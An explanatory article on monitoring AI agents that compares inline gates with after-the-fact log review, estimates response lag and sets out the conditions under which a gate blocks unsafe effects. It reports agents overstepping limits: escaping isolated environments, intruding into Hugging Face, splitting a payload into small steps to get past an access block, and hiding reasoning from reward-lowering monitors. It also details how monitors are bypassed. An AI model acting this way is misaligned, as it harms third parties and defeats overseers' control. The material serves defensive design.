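# Monitoring AI Agents: Pausing Actions to Check Them or Watching from Outside

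## How AI agents act and where a monitor can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, until the task ends or somebody stops it. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers and maintain servers. Because these actions change things outside the conversation, operators often add a monitor, which is a second program, sometimes backed by a person, that checks what the agent does.

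A monitor can check each action before letting it proceed, or it can read records of the actions while the agent keeps working. Holding an action gives the monitor a chance to stop it before it does harm, but this slows the agent down, and someone has to build the monitor into the system so that each action passes through it. Reading records is often easier to set up, and one monitor may serve several agents, but it detects a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. Computer security has used both designs for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

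### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. The exchange between the two follows a fixed pattern.

In an invented example, a company keeps its files in cloud storage, in named containers called buckets, and an engineer tells an agent to delete old buckets that nobody uses. The agent's software sends the model this instruction along with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that lists buckets and one that deletes them. The model outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text that gives a tool's name and its arguments, to list the buckets. The software runs the listing tool and adds the result to the text the model will read next. The list includes a bucket named "invoices-2023", untouched for fourteen months, so the model outputs a call to the deletion tool with that name as its argument. The software passes the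 call to the cloud provider, which deletes the bucket, although the finance department needed those invoices for an audit. The model then receives confirmation that the deletion succeeded and moves on to the next bucket.

Mintlify's *01 core concepts*, a course page on a common tool protocol, describes the same steps. A client sends the tool's name and parameters to a server, which runs a function or queries a database. The client then passes the structured result back to the model to use in its work.

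For a monitor, the deletion has three stages: the attempt, the release and the effect. The attempt is the tool call itself, a few lines of text in memory. At this stage every invoice is still in place. The release happens when the software passes the call to whatever will carry it out. The effect is that the bucket no longer exists. The model receives the confirmation after that, so a monitor that reads just the results detects a deletion only after it has happened.

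The moment of release depends on where the monitor stands. If the monitor wraps the deletion tool, release happens when the software calls that tool. An access check at the cloud provider could still refuse the call a little later. Once the provider has deleted the bucket, no monitor can stop the action, and the company can recover the data only if it has a backup.

An attempted action may not take effect, so it helps to record attempts and effects separately. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a Python package that connects monitors to agents. In one of its integration tests, a client asked a server to run two tools. The harmless one, "echo", ran, but the monitor blocked the other, "delete_records", before the request reached the server's function. An accurate log of that session would contain two attempts and one effect.

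Mixing them up can make a monitor refuse approved requests. Suppose a monitor treats any unapproved deletion request as a violation and refuses every request after recording one. It correctly blocks the first unapproved request. Then the engineer approves a different deletion, and the monitor refuses that too, although no bucket has been deleted. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and points out that it is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe. He proposes instead a gate that checks whether the current request is permissible given what has happened so far, with a separate audit record that keeps the rejected attempt.

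### Five places to stand

The deletion passes through several layers of software between the model's text and the bucket's removal. A boundary is a place where a monitor can observe or pause the agent's activity. Five boundaries come up often, and the deletion looks different at each.

The agent framework is the library that runs the agent's loop. LangGraph, for instance, lets a developer lay out an agent's steps as a graph. A monitor in the framework can get the most information, including the tool call with its arguments and often the model's messages and the state of the workflow. But it gets only what passes through the framework's own components. Ferrando notes that if a developer contacts the model provider with a plain web request, the LangGraph callbacks report no model event, and the developer has to instrument that request separately.

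A monitor can also stand one step further out, at the tool protocol, the agreed format in which agents address tools. The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives a sample request for the specification of July 28, 2026. The request is a short web message whose header contains the method ("tools/call") and the tool's name, and whose body repeats the name and adds the arguments. A monitor could therefore identify every call to a deletion tool from the header alone, but it would have to read the body to learn which bucket the call would delete. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server now validates and processes each request independently. This makes servers easier to run in parallel, but a monitor that needs to consider earlier steps has to keep that history itself.

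According to the glossary of the software vendor Zuplo, MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own, so the MCP specification calls for a human who can deny a tool call. A person who clicks "allow" or "deny" is also a monitor, but a slow one.

On the network, the deletion is a stream of packets from one machine to another. Most such traffic is encrypted, so a monitor there can detect that the agent's machine contacted the cloud provider and how much data it sent, but probably not much else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) states that network sensors cannot detect attacks inside encrypted traffic, and recommends that organisations read the data before encryption or after decryption.

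The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs go through it whenever they open a file, start another program or connect to a network. If the agent deletes the bucket by running a command-line program, a monitor in the kernel can record that program's name and arguments, including the bucket's name. If the agent sends an MCP request to a remote server instead, the kernel on the agent's machine handles only an outgoing connection. The kernel has no information in either case about why the agent deleted the bucket.

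The last boundary is the stored log, which the framework, tool server or cloud provider writes as events happen. A log can combine evidence from all the other boundaries and cover whole trajectories, but it contains only what somebody chose to record.

Even a perfect monitor can make mistakes if the boundary it watches doesn't carry the information it needs. Ferrando ran an experiment in which an agent obtained approval for an incident inside LangGraph and then sent a report about it through MCP. Each report needed approval for its own incident. With events from both boundaries, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and passed both safe ones. With MCP events alone, they blocked all eight, because the evidence of approval never crossed the MCP boundary. The test was scripted and had only eight requests, so it doesn't measure error rates in practice.

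### The test: does the action wait?

At most of these boundaries, a monitor can either make the action wait while the monitor decides, or watch without delaying the action.

In inline interception, an action waits until the monitor allows or refuses it. In out-of-band observation, the action goes ahead whatever the monitor concludes, and the monitor works from a record or a copy. The distinction applies separately to each kind of action at each boundary, so a single monitor can be inline for deletions and out-of-band for harmless listings.

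AgenticRV builds in this distinction. Its adapters, the pieces of code that connect it to a framework or protocol, produce two kinds of event. An observation event reports activity without pausing it. An adapter issues a decision event before an operation it controls, and holds the operation while it queries the monitors.

An observation event can look exactly like a decision event. Ferrando writes an event as e = ⟨ι, a, k, t, d⟩, where ι is an identifier, a the adapter that produced the event, k its kind, t a timestamp and d the data, which can include a phase such as "before" or "after". An event belongs to the subset of decision events, E_dec, when the adapter actually retains the operation, regardless of the event's kind or phase. For example, an MCP request marked "before" is still passive if the adapter is configured only to observe.

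In the storage example, a monitor might receive the message "about to delete invoices-2023". After sending this message, one installation waits for the monitor's reply, while another deletes the bucket immediately, perhaps before the monitor has read the message. So when a product advertises "pre-execution" events, it is useful to ask its maker what happens to an action that the monitor rejects.

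| Boundary | The action waits | The action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | A wrapper calls the deletion tool only after the monitor allows it | A callback sends the monitor a copy of the call |
| Tool protocol | A proxy keeps the MCP request until it has an answer | The proxy forwards the request and reports it |
| Network | A sensor in the traffic's path passes or drops packets | A tap gives the sensor a copy of the packets |
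| Kernel | A security hook can make the system call fail | A probe records the system call |
| Stored log | No such arrangement | A program reads the entries |

A monitor that can pause some operations at a boundary may only be able to observe others. In AgenticRV's LangGraph adapter, only three operations can wait for a decision: starting the graph through the package's proxy, explicitly updating its state, and calling a tool that the developer has wrapped. The adapter can only observe individual graph steps, model output, retries and checkpoints. The package's adapter for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents delegate work to one another, can hold an outgoing task request. It can only observe status updates from the remote agent, and Ferrando stresses that receiving one gives no control over the agent that sent it.

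### What the test does not ask

Whether an action waits for the monitor is a separate question from where the monitor runs, though people often confuse the two. "Inline" suggests something inside the agent's own code, but a logging callback can run in the agent's process without being able to stop anything. AgenticRV accepts monitors that run as separate web services, and it can make a tool call wait for their reply just as it waits for a local function. Location does matter for tampering, because hostile code in the same process might interfere with the monitor. Ferrando states explicitly that his interface does not isolate malicious Python code in the same process.

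The test also applies regardless of how the monitor reaches its verdict. A monitor can check a fixed list of protected buckets before the deletion tool runs, or check yesterday's log against that list overnight. A language model asked whether a deletion looks reasonable can also do either job. AgenticRV can record a session and replay its events without triggering any live intervention, so the same monitor can judge the same deletion in both settings. Its verdict in replay may be just as correct, but it comes after the invoices have been deleted. Slow methods tend to run outside the action's path because of the delay they add, which is perhaps why people associate rules with gates and models with log review.

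The distinction between raising an alert and refusing an action is easier to confuse with the distinction between out-of-band and inline monitoring. An inline monitor can hold the deletion, classify it as unusual but acceptable, notify an engineer and let it through. The monitor is still inline because the deletion waited for a verdict that could have been a refusal. AgenticRV's decision boundaries support logging as a reaction, alongside allowing, blocking and replacing. A program that only reads logs can cancel the agent's credentials in response to the deletion, but it is still out-of-band with respect to that deletion.

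### Awkward cases

A kernel probe is a small piece of code that runs whenever the kernel reaches a chosen point, for example when a program starts. The program pauses briefly while the probe writes its record. A probe that only records is still out-of-band, because the kernel continues regardless of what the probe wrote.

A kernel security hook can sit at nearly the same point, but it counts as inline interception because the kernel calls it before completing the operation and checks its return value. If that value is an error, the system call fails and the program never starts. The classification holds even if the hook allows 999 calls out of 1,000, and even though the agent's developer may not know the hook exists. The term "kernel-level monitoring" can therefore refer to either design.

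A log reader that can end the agent's session is still out-of-band for any particular action, because its response can only affect what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the log reader sees the entry for "invoices-2023" and shuts the agent down before the agent reaches the next bucket. This saves the next bucket, but the agent didn't need the log reader's approval for either deletion, and if it had worked faster, both buckets would be gone.

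A gate can also end up only watching a particular action. Each monitor in AgenticRV has a deadline, and an answer that arrives after the decision is final has no effect. If the operator has chosen to fail open, letting actions through when the monitor gives no usable answer, a monitor that misses its deadline cannot stop the action.

The hardest case to classify is a network security sensor running in simulation mode. Some sensors in the traffic's path have this mode, which suppresses all blocking and reports what the sensor would have blocked, so that administrators can tune the settings before they switch blocking on. By the test above, a sensor in this mode is out-of-band, since its verdict does not affect whether any packet gets through. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* would still class it as inline, because NIST sorts sensors by the route of the traffic.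 Both usages are defensible, but the first is safer for an agent's operator because it does not treat a monitor as able to block actions when its blocking is switched off.

### Older versions of the same choice

The idea of a check that every action must pass dates back at least to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force commissioned a study on sharing one computer among users with different security clearances. The resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), describes a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. In the storage example, the agent would have a row, "invoices-2023" would have a column, and the cell where they meet might contain "read" but not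 "delete".

The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson illustrated these requirements with a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 running GCOS III. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while most parts of the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so it did not meet the second requirement. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

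Those requirements are stricter than the definition of inline interception, under which the action only has to wait. A gate on MCP calls that the agent can bypass by running a shell command is still inline, but it is not a reference monitor. A gate that uses a large language model to reach its verdicts is far too large to meet the size requirement, however accurate it is.

Intrusion detection is an older example of watching from outside. A 1980 report described an early form of it, tools to help administrators review audit trails. On a network, a hardware tap connects to the cable and gives a sensor a copy of everything that passes. Many switches have a spanning port that does a similar job. It is cheaper than a tap but may miss traffic when the switch is busy. An intrusion detection system reads these copies and raises alarms. An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic,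 like a firewall, and can drop what it recognises as an attack.

The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* dates from 2007, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it, but its advice on placement applies to agents almost unchanged. The guide recommends placing a sensor inline if it is supposed to prevent attacks and leaving it passive if it is not. A passive sensor works from a copy of the traffic, so it cannot reliably stop the original. Engineers tried to solve this with session sniping, in which a passive sensor sends a forged reset message to both ends of a connection so that each responds as if the other had closed it. According to the guide, the reset often arrives too late, because the sensor must first capture the traffic, analyse it and recognise the attack, and the reset must then cross the network while the attack is already under way.

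## How long harm can run when the monitor only watches

A monitor that reads an agent's records, like a network sensor that tries session sniping, has to act before the harm is done, and it usually starts later than the sensor. The sensor captures packets as they pass, while the monitor may still be waiting for a log to arrive, or for the agent to finish its session, long after a deletion it should report.

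The response lag is the time between an unsafe effect and a response from a person or program. It determines how much more the agent can do in the meantime.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the agent in the storage example deletes "invoices-2023" at 10:00. The cloud provider writes a log entry, which reaches the monitor at 10:02. The monitor reviews entries in batches, so it waits until the agent finishes its first batch of buckets at 10:20. A language model takes a minute to read the batch and raises an alert. The engineer on duty is in a meeting and doesn't open the alert until 10:33. She spends four minutes finding out whether anyone approved the deletion, then cancels the agent's credentials at 10:38.

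The lag is 38 minutes, and it has five parts:

L = d + g + a + h + s

Here d is the time taken to deliver the record (2 minutes), g to group events (18), a to analyze them (1), h for human review, including the wait for a person (16), and s for the stop or repair (1). A model that analyzes events twice as fast would save this company 30 seconds.

Records can reach the monitor late even when the network is fast. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents verify new clients and pull their credit histories. Several companies hold the records of what those agents do, and they don't share them. If a record never reaches the monitor, the lag has no upper limit.

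Operators can choose to wait for a whole batch or session before the monitor checks it, which gives the monitor more context but adds minutes of delay. A monitor that matches records from two sources also has to wait for the slower one.

Analysis often happens in stages, because examining everything closely would take too much computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, describes such a system for the company's own models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, light classifiers screen much of the activity first. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent work, an investigating agent looks into whatever the reviewer flags, and for sensitive work a further stage compares the conversation with network logs. A serious case passes through more stages than a harmless one, so it probably takes longer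 to analyse.

Once the monitor raises an alert, a person has to review it. NDTV Profit reports that a high-priority security alert typically reaches OpenAI's staff 15 minutes after the initial alert, when paging is on. Few companies can count on that speed. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff experience burnout. False alarms delay the review of real ones. If 12 alerts arrive each hour and the reviewers can clear ten, 16 alerts are waiting after an eight-hour shift, and a new one waits about an hour and a half.

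The stop itself can be quick. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay, which comes from a cache that helps the system handle the number of requests.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes clear that the 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives, so they cover s and none of the other four parts. The research process may also keep running after it loses access to the model. A deletion script that an agent had already started could presumably carry on. OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35 seconds.

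### Counting the actions

If an agent works at a steady rate r, the number of actions it completes before the response is roughly

N = r × L

An agent that completes one action every 6 seconds completes 300 during a 30-minute lag. Fifty such agents running in parallel with the same fault would complete 15,000.

N counts opportunities for harm, and most of the 300 actions may be harmless. If one in a hundred is unsafe, three unsafe actions get through. The count can also be a poor measure of damage, since a single command can delete ten thousand files. Agents work in bursts, so the number of actions in a given half-hour could be well above or below the average.

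The formula is perhaps more useful for finding the longest lag an operator can accept. An operator who can tolerate ten further actions from this agent needs a lag of one minute or less. Human review will rarely fit into a minute, so the operator would have to slow the agent down, let a program stop it, or hold important actions until they are checked.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

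In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. These agents are a sensitive test case because they can access some internal systems and inspect the code and documentation of their safeguards.

Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor runs on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reads the full conversation: the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, and the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working something out. It then assigns a category and a severity level, and people review the suspicious cases.

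In five months the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. There was fewer than one moderate alert per ten thousand trajectories, so OpenAI is unlikely to face the queue in the earlier example.

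Less than 0.1% of the traffic escaped the monitor, mainly in custom or local setups. At this volume, that could still be thousands of sessions.

It's harder to tell how much the monitor missed in the traffic it did read. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that they hadn't. This is a fairly weak test, since employees can only report what they notice. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on real traffic.

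Tarre writes that the monitor reviews interactions within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The delay between an action and its review can therefore be much longer than 30 minutes, and it is longest for the earliest actions. If an agent does something unsafe in minute 5 of a four-hour session, the review may come as late as minute 270, 265 minutes after the action. That is almost nine times as long as the 30-minute window, and it doesn't include the time a person needs to respond.

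The formula can't use the 265 minutes directly, because the agent stops acting at minute 240. At one action every 6 seconds, it completes 2,350 more actions after the unsafe one, and a faster review would not reduce that number. A monitor that waits for the session to end can only help people repair the damage or prevent it from happening again. In one case, OpenAI rewrote a developer prompt that had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

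OpenAI said in March that a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful for security and could eventually allow it to check actions before they run. By October the company had shortened the grouping stage. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer model now checks internal coding traffic at the end of each turn (the work between a user's message and the agent's reply). It also checks whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

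A single turn can still last for hours, which is probably why OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An action taken in minute 5 would then be reviewed by minute 35, however long the session lasted. Monitoring has also expanded to all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026).

### Effects that nobody can undo

How much a lag matters depends on what a late response can still repair. Suppose each of the 300 actions in the estimate made a private file readable by the whole company. A script can make all 300 files private again, and the lasting harm is whatever colleagues read in the meantime. If each action instead sent an email to a customer, a response after half an hour can stop further emails but can't undo the 300 already sent.

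OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a small incident involving an internal model that was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the benchmark's instructions, participants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and the model opened a public one.

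OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used its method. Six later record submissions cite it, with step counts falling from 3,030 to 2,890. One of the six came from Opus 4.7, another company's model, which found the pull request during a separate evaluation.

The method was a better way of lowering the learning rate during training, so the harm was probably slight. If the information had been a password or a list of patients, the same sequence of events would have done much more harm. Closing the pull request formally ended the unsafe action, but the information had already spread. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents, and has since added a monitor that can pause a session.

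Many effects lie in between, because people can undo them for a limited time. If the cloud provider keeps deleted buckets recoverable for seven days, the finance department can get its invoices back even after a lag of 265 minutes. A public post can be undone only until the first stranger copies it, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. So whether 30 minutes is a short lag depends on the effect, and the answer may differ for each of an agent's tools.

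### Lags in the incidents of 2026

Some of the lags that companies and journalists reported in 2026 were far longer than half an hour. These lags measure how long people took to discover a problem and end it, so they are weak evidence of how well a working monitor would have done.

In March an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. A single action can expose data, and the harm then depends on who reads it during those two hours, not on how many actions an agent could complete in that time (1,200 at one every 6 seconds).

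The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has the longest timeline. It was carried out by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models. According to Hugging Face's dates, given in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first action Hugging Face could recover took place on July 9, the agents entered its production systems on July 11, and it cut off their access on July 13.

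Finding out whose agents they were took another week. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. On July 19 OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems. It contacted Hugging Face again the next day about credentials it had found while investigating, and only then realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

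The lag is therefore two days from the entry to the cut-off, four days from the first recovered action to the cut-off, or nine days from the entry to the attribution. The first two figures matter most for the harm to Hugging Face, because it could end the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that is right, Hugging Face detected the attack on about the day of entry and spent most of the two days responding, so a faster detector alone might not have helped much.

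Hugging Face's daily totals for the incident add up to 17,613 actions from July 9 to July 13, an average of one every 19 to 24 seconds, depending on when access ended on the last day. At that rate, an agent could take roughly 75 to 95 actions during a 30-minute lag, compared with 300 for the invented agent.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the evaluations in which the incident began, so the monitor described in March didn't fail here. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its newer monitors switched on. In that replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

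OpenAI believes this would have been early enough to interrupt the agents. Given the size of the margin, it may well be right, but it ran the replay itself and nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also improved the monitors after this incident, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. A replay can only show when the alert would have fired, so we don't know how long staff would have taken in July to believe it and act on it.

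A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was still under way then, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, so the team could investigate while they could still stop it. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

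Those 18 minutes cover delivery, grouping, analysis and the wait for a reviewer, but not the time the reviewer took to decide or the time needed to stop the agent. An agent acting every 6 seconds could complete 180 actions in 18 minutes. The figure comes from a single case that OpenAI selected, and nobody outside the company can say how typical it was.

### Why an operator might still choose to watch

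OpenAI has the engineers to build gates, but it still does much of its checking after the agent acts, partly because a later reviewer has more time. A gate has to return a decision within seconds or the agent sits idle. The investigating agent in OpenAI's October system can read the available transcripts, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code to examine the evidence. There would hardly be time for all that before every tool call. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening to the next stage, to find out what the screening misses.

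Late review can also use the whole trajectory. One of the agents Tarre describes hit an "Access is denied" error and tried to bypass it by building a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. OpenAI describes a similar case in its July account and argues that monitoring for long tasks should also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

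A gate can keep a history and check whether the pieces of an agent's work add up to something harmful, but when it checks the first harmless-looking piece, the later ones don't exist yet. A reviewer who comes afterwards can see all the pieces, but by then the agent may have put them together and used them.

The third reason applies to training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for doing tasks well, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If a monitor lowers the reward whenever the model's reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. OpenAI says it has observed agents doing this, so when a monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged. Training also doesn't have to wait for each investigation. A gate that blocked the action would probably make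 the model fail some tasks and so affect its reward indirectly, but how much this would teach the model to hide its reasoning is an open question.

The simplest argument for only watching an agent is that many mistakes are easy to reverse. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match the amount of monitoring to the risk, and contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. If somebody can easily correct a bad summary the next day, there is little point in making the agent wait for permission to write it.

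This argument depends on the operator knowing in advance which effects the agent can cause. The speedrun task looked safe by that standard, since the model was told to post its results only to Slack. Late review is enough when the agent's environment limits it to reversible effects, but an instruction alone doesn't impose that limit. An overnight review is soon enough for an agent that can write only to a private copy of the code, which nobody merges before morning. If the same agent can also reach the public internet, the review may come too late, even if nobody asked the agent to publish anything.

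## When pausing an action prevents its effect

If an agent can publish to the internet or delete buckets that have no backup, its operator needs the check to come before the action. That requires holding the action, but holding it isn't enough to guarantee that its effect is prevented. While one deletion waits for its check, another may run, or the checking program may crash and let the deletion go ahead.

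Ferrando sets out four conditions under which a gate keeps every completed effect safe. The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the conditions, because ordinary software can break each of them.

### The argument

Suppose the company in the storage example adds a rule that the agent may delete a bucket only while the archive holds a copy of it. Let u be the sequence of effects the agent has completed so far, x the effect it is requesting now, and ux the sequence u followed by x. Let L be the set of all sequences that obey the rule. L contains "copy A, delete A" but not "copy A, delete B".

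L has to contain the empty sequence, since an agent that has done nothing has broken no rule. It also has to be prefix-closed, meaning that if a sequence is safe, so is every shorter sequence it starts with. A violation is therefore permanent. Once the agent has deleted B without a copy, no later action can bring the sequence back into L.

The four conditions are:

1. Every effect passes through a boundary where the gate can hold it.
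2. Decisions and effects happen in series, so the gate compares x with the true u.
3. A mandatory synchronous check refuses every x that would take the sequence out of L. (No action can skip the check, and each action waits for the verdict.)
4. A refusal, or a failure of the monitor, really blocks the action.

The proof is by induction. At the start u is empty, so it belongs to L. Suppose u belongs to L when the agent requests x. If the gate blocks x, then x doesn't happen and u stays the same. If x happens, the gate must have allowed it, and the gate allows x only when ux belongs to L. Either way the sequence is still in L, and the same reasoning applies to the next request.

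This works only for some rules. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a similar gate can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point. The archive rule meets this condition, but a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not. The confirmation is still in the future when the agent requests the payment, so the gate must either release a payment that may never be confirmed or refuse one that would have been confirmed. To get round this, *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that can hold an effect in a staging area and decide on it later, though this presumably helps only with effects that can wait.

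### Actions that never reach the gate

The proof fails most simply when the agent can use a client that the gate doesn't wrap. Suppose the gate wraps the deletion tool, but the agent also has a command line with the cloud provider's own program installed. A deletion through that program changes u without any decision by the gate.

The gate's later decisions can then be wrong too. If the agent removes the archive copy of a bucket from the command line, the gate's record still lists the copy. The gate then allows the agent to delete the original through the wrapped tool, and the company loses both.

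A configuration error can have the same result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are programs that run at set points in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, and a pattern called a matcher determines which calls trigger the hook. To cover every tool on an MCP server named "memory", the matcher needs a wildcard at the end. Without one, "mcp__memory" matches none of them, according to Anthropic's reference page for hooks. If a plugin supplies the server, the tool names also contain the plugin's name, so a matcher written for the plain server name doesn't match them either. In both cases, the calls proceed without triggering the hook.

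Even a complete list of tools may not be enough. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, had to exclude 117 of 1,000 runs of Llama 3.3 70B because the model invented tool names. Any code that tries to act on an unknown name needs a gate too. Operators can also use network or kernel rules to force traffic through the gate, though this takes more integration work.

### Two actions at the same time

Suppose an agent may transfer at most $100 a day to any one recipient. It has sent nothing yet, and two requests for $60 to the same person reach the gate together. The gate checks each against an empty transfer history and releases both, so the recipient gets $120. Each decision was correct for the history the gate used, but that history was out of date by the time the second transfer ran.

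Ferrando points out that an ordered log doesn't solve this. The gate has to check and release an action in one indivisible step, so that no other effect can come in between. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorisation rules, similarly deducts quotas and approvals before the tool runs, so only $40 would be left when the second transfer was checked. If the first transfer failed after the deduction, someone would presumably have to restore the $60. Ordering the agent's own actions doesn't solve the separate problem of changes that other people and programs make after a check.

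Common agent frameworks don't make other actions in the same step wait while an approval is pending. Khan built small test workflows in which one step contained both a request for human approval and another action with a side effect. In all five frameworks that offer approval before an action, the other action ran while the approval was pending. The five frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. A sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so this test didn't apply to it.

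Khan then ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph to see how far the problem extends. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. The problem is therefore narrow and predictable, but a faster reviewer can't prevent it, because the effects in the same step finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer the request.

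It's debatable whether this is a fault. The action that needed approval did wait, and Khan says the frameworks never formally promised to stop everything else. But suppose a parallel action removes a bucket's archive copy while a reviewer is deciding whether to let the agent delete the bucket. A reviewer who approves the deletion would be relying on an outdated history, in which the archive copy still exists.

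Models vary widely in how often they produce such plans. Across ten invented tasks, GPT-4o put a sensitive call in the same turn as a harmless lookup in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%, while DeepSeek's V4-flash never did in 975 runs. Those lookups only read data, so the rates measure how often the pattern occurs, not how often it does harm. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time. But an operator shouldn't rely on a model's usual behavior, because an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads can reliably produce the pattern.

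### A rule that misses a case

A gate that handles every action in turn still blocks only what its rules cover. Ferrando tests this with an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint of the system, makes a repair and sends a report outside the company. A script supplies the actions, and every tool runs behind the gate and records its effect in a ledger.

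Two monitors checked actions at the gate. One used Reelay, an existing program for checking rules about the order and timing of events. It allowed a repair only if an approval had completed within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. It also refused any report labelled secret, but it received only the label, not the text. The other monitor was a short program that received a report's text and destination but no information about approvals. It refused any report whose destination was outside a fixed list or whose text contained "INTERNAL_API_KEY=".

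Ferrando ran seven scripted paths, with 34 tool decisions in all, under four configurations: no monitor, each monitor alone, and both. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. With no monitor, all six ran. The other configurations gave these results:

| Unsafe request | Reelay alone | Report monitor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair without approval | Refused | Ran | Refused |
| Repair with an approval that was too old | Refused | Ran | Refused |
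| Report to an unlisted destination | Ran | Refused | Refused |
| Secret report with the right label | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Secret report with the wrong label | Ran | Refused | Refused |
| Secret report, then a public one | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Total that ran | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

No configuration refused any of the 28 safe requests. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but not the same two, so the combination stopped all six.

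No improvement to Reelay's rule could have caught the wrongly labelled report without also refusing a harmless one, because Reelay would have received exactly the same input for both. Ferrando proves more generally that if two histories look identical to a monitor but need different answers, no monitor with that view can answer both correctly.

The same thing happened in his experiment across LangGraph and MCP. When he removed the labels that tied each approval to its incident, an approval for one incident let through a report about another.

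The zero in the last column is weak evidence about how well such a gate would work in practice. Ferrando chose both the rules and the requests, so the unsafe requests were kinds his rules covered. A key written in any other format would have passed the text check. He also describes the limits of six and three steps as illustrative. Even if the six unsafe requests had been a random sample, refusing all six would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a gate that misses up to 39% of unsafe requests. On the same assumption, wrongly refusing none of the 28 safe requests would be consistent with a gate that wrongly refuses up to about 10% of them in general use.

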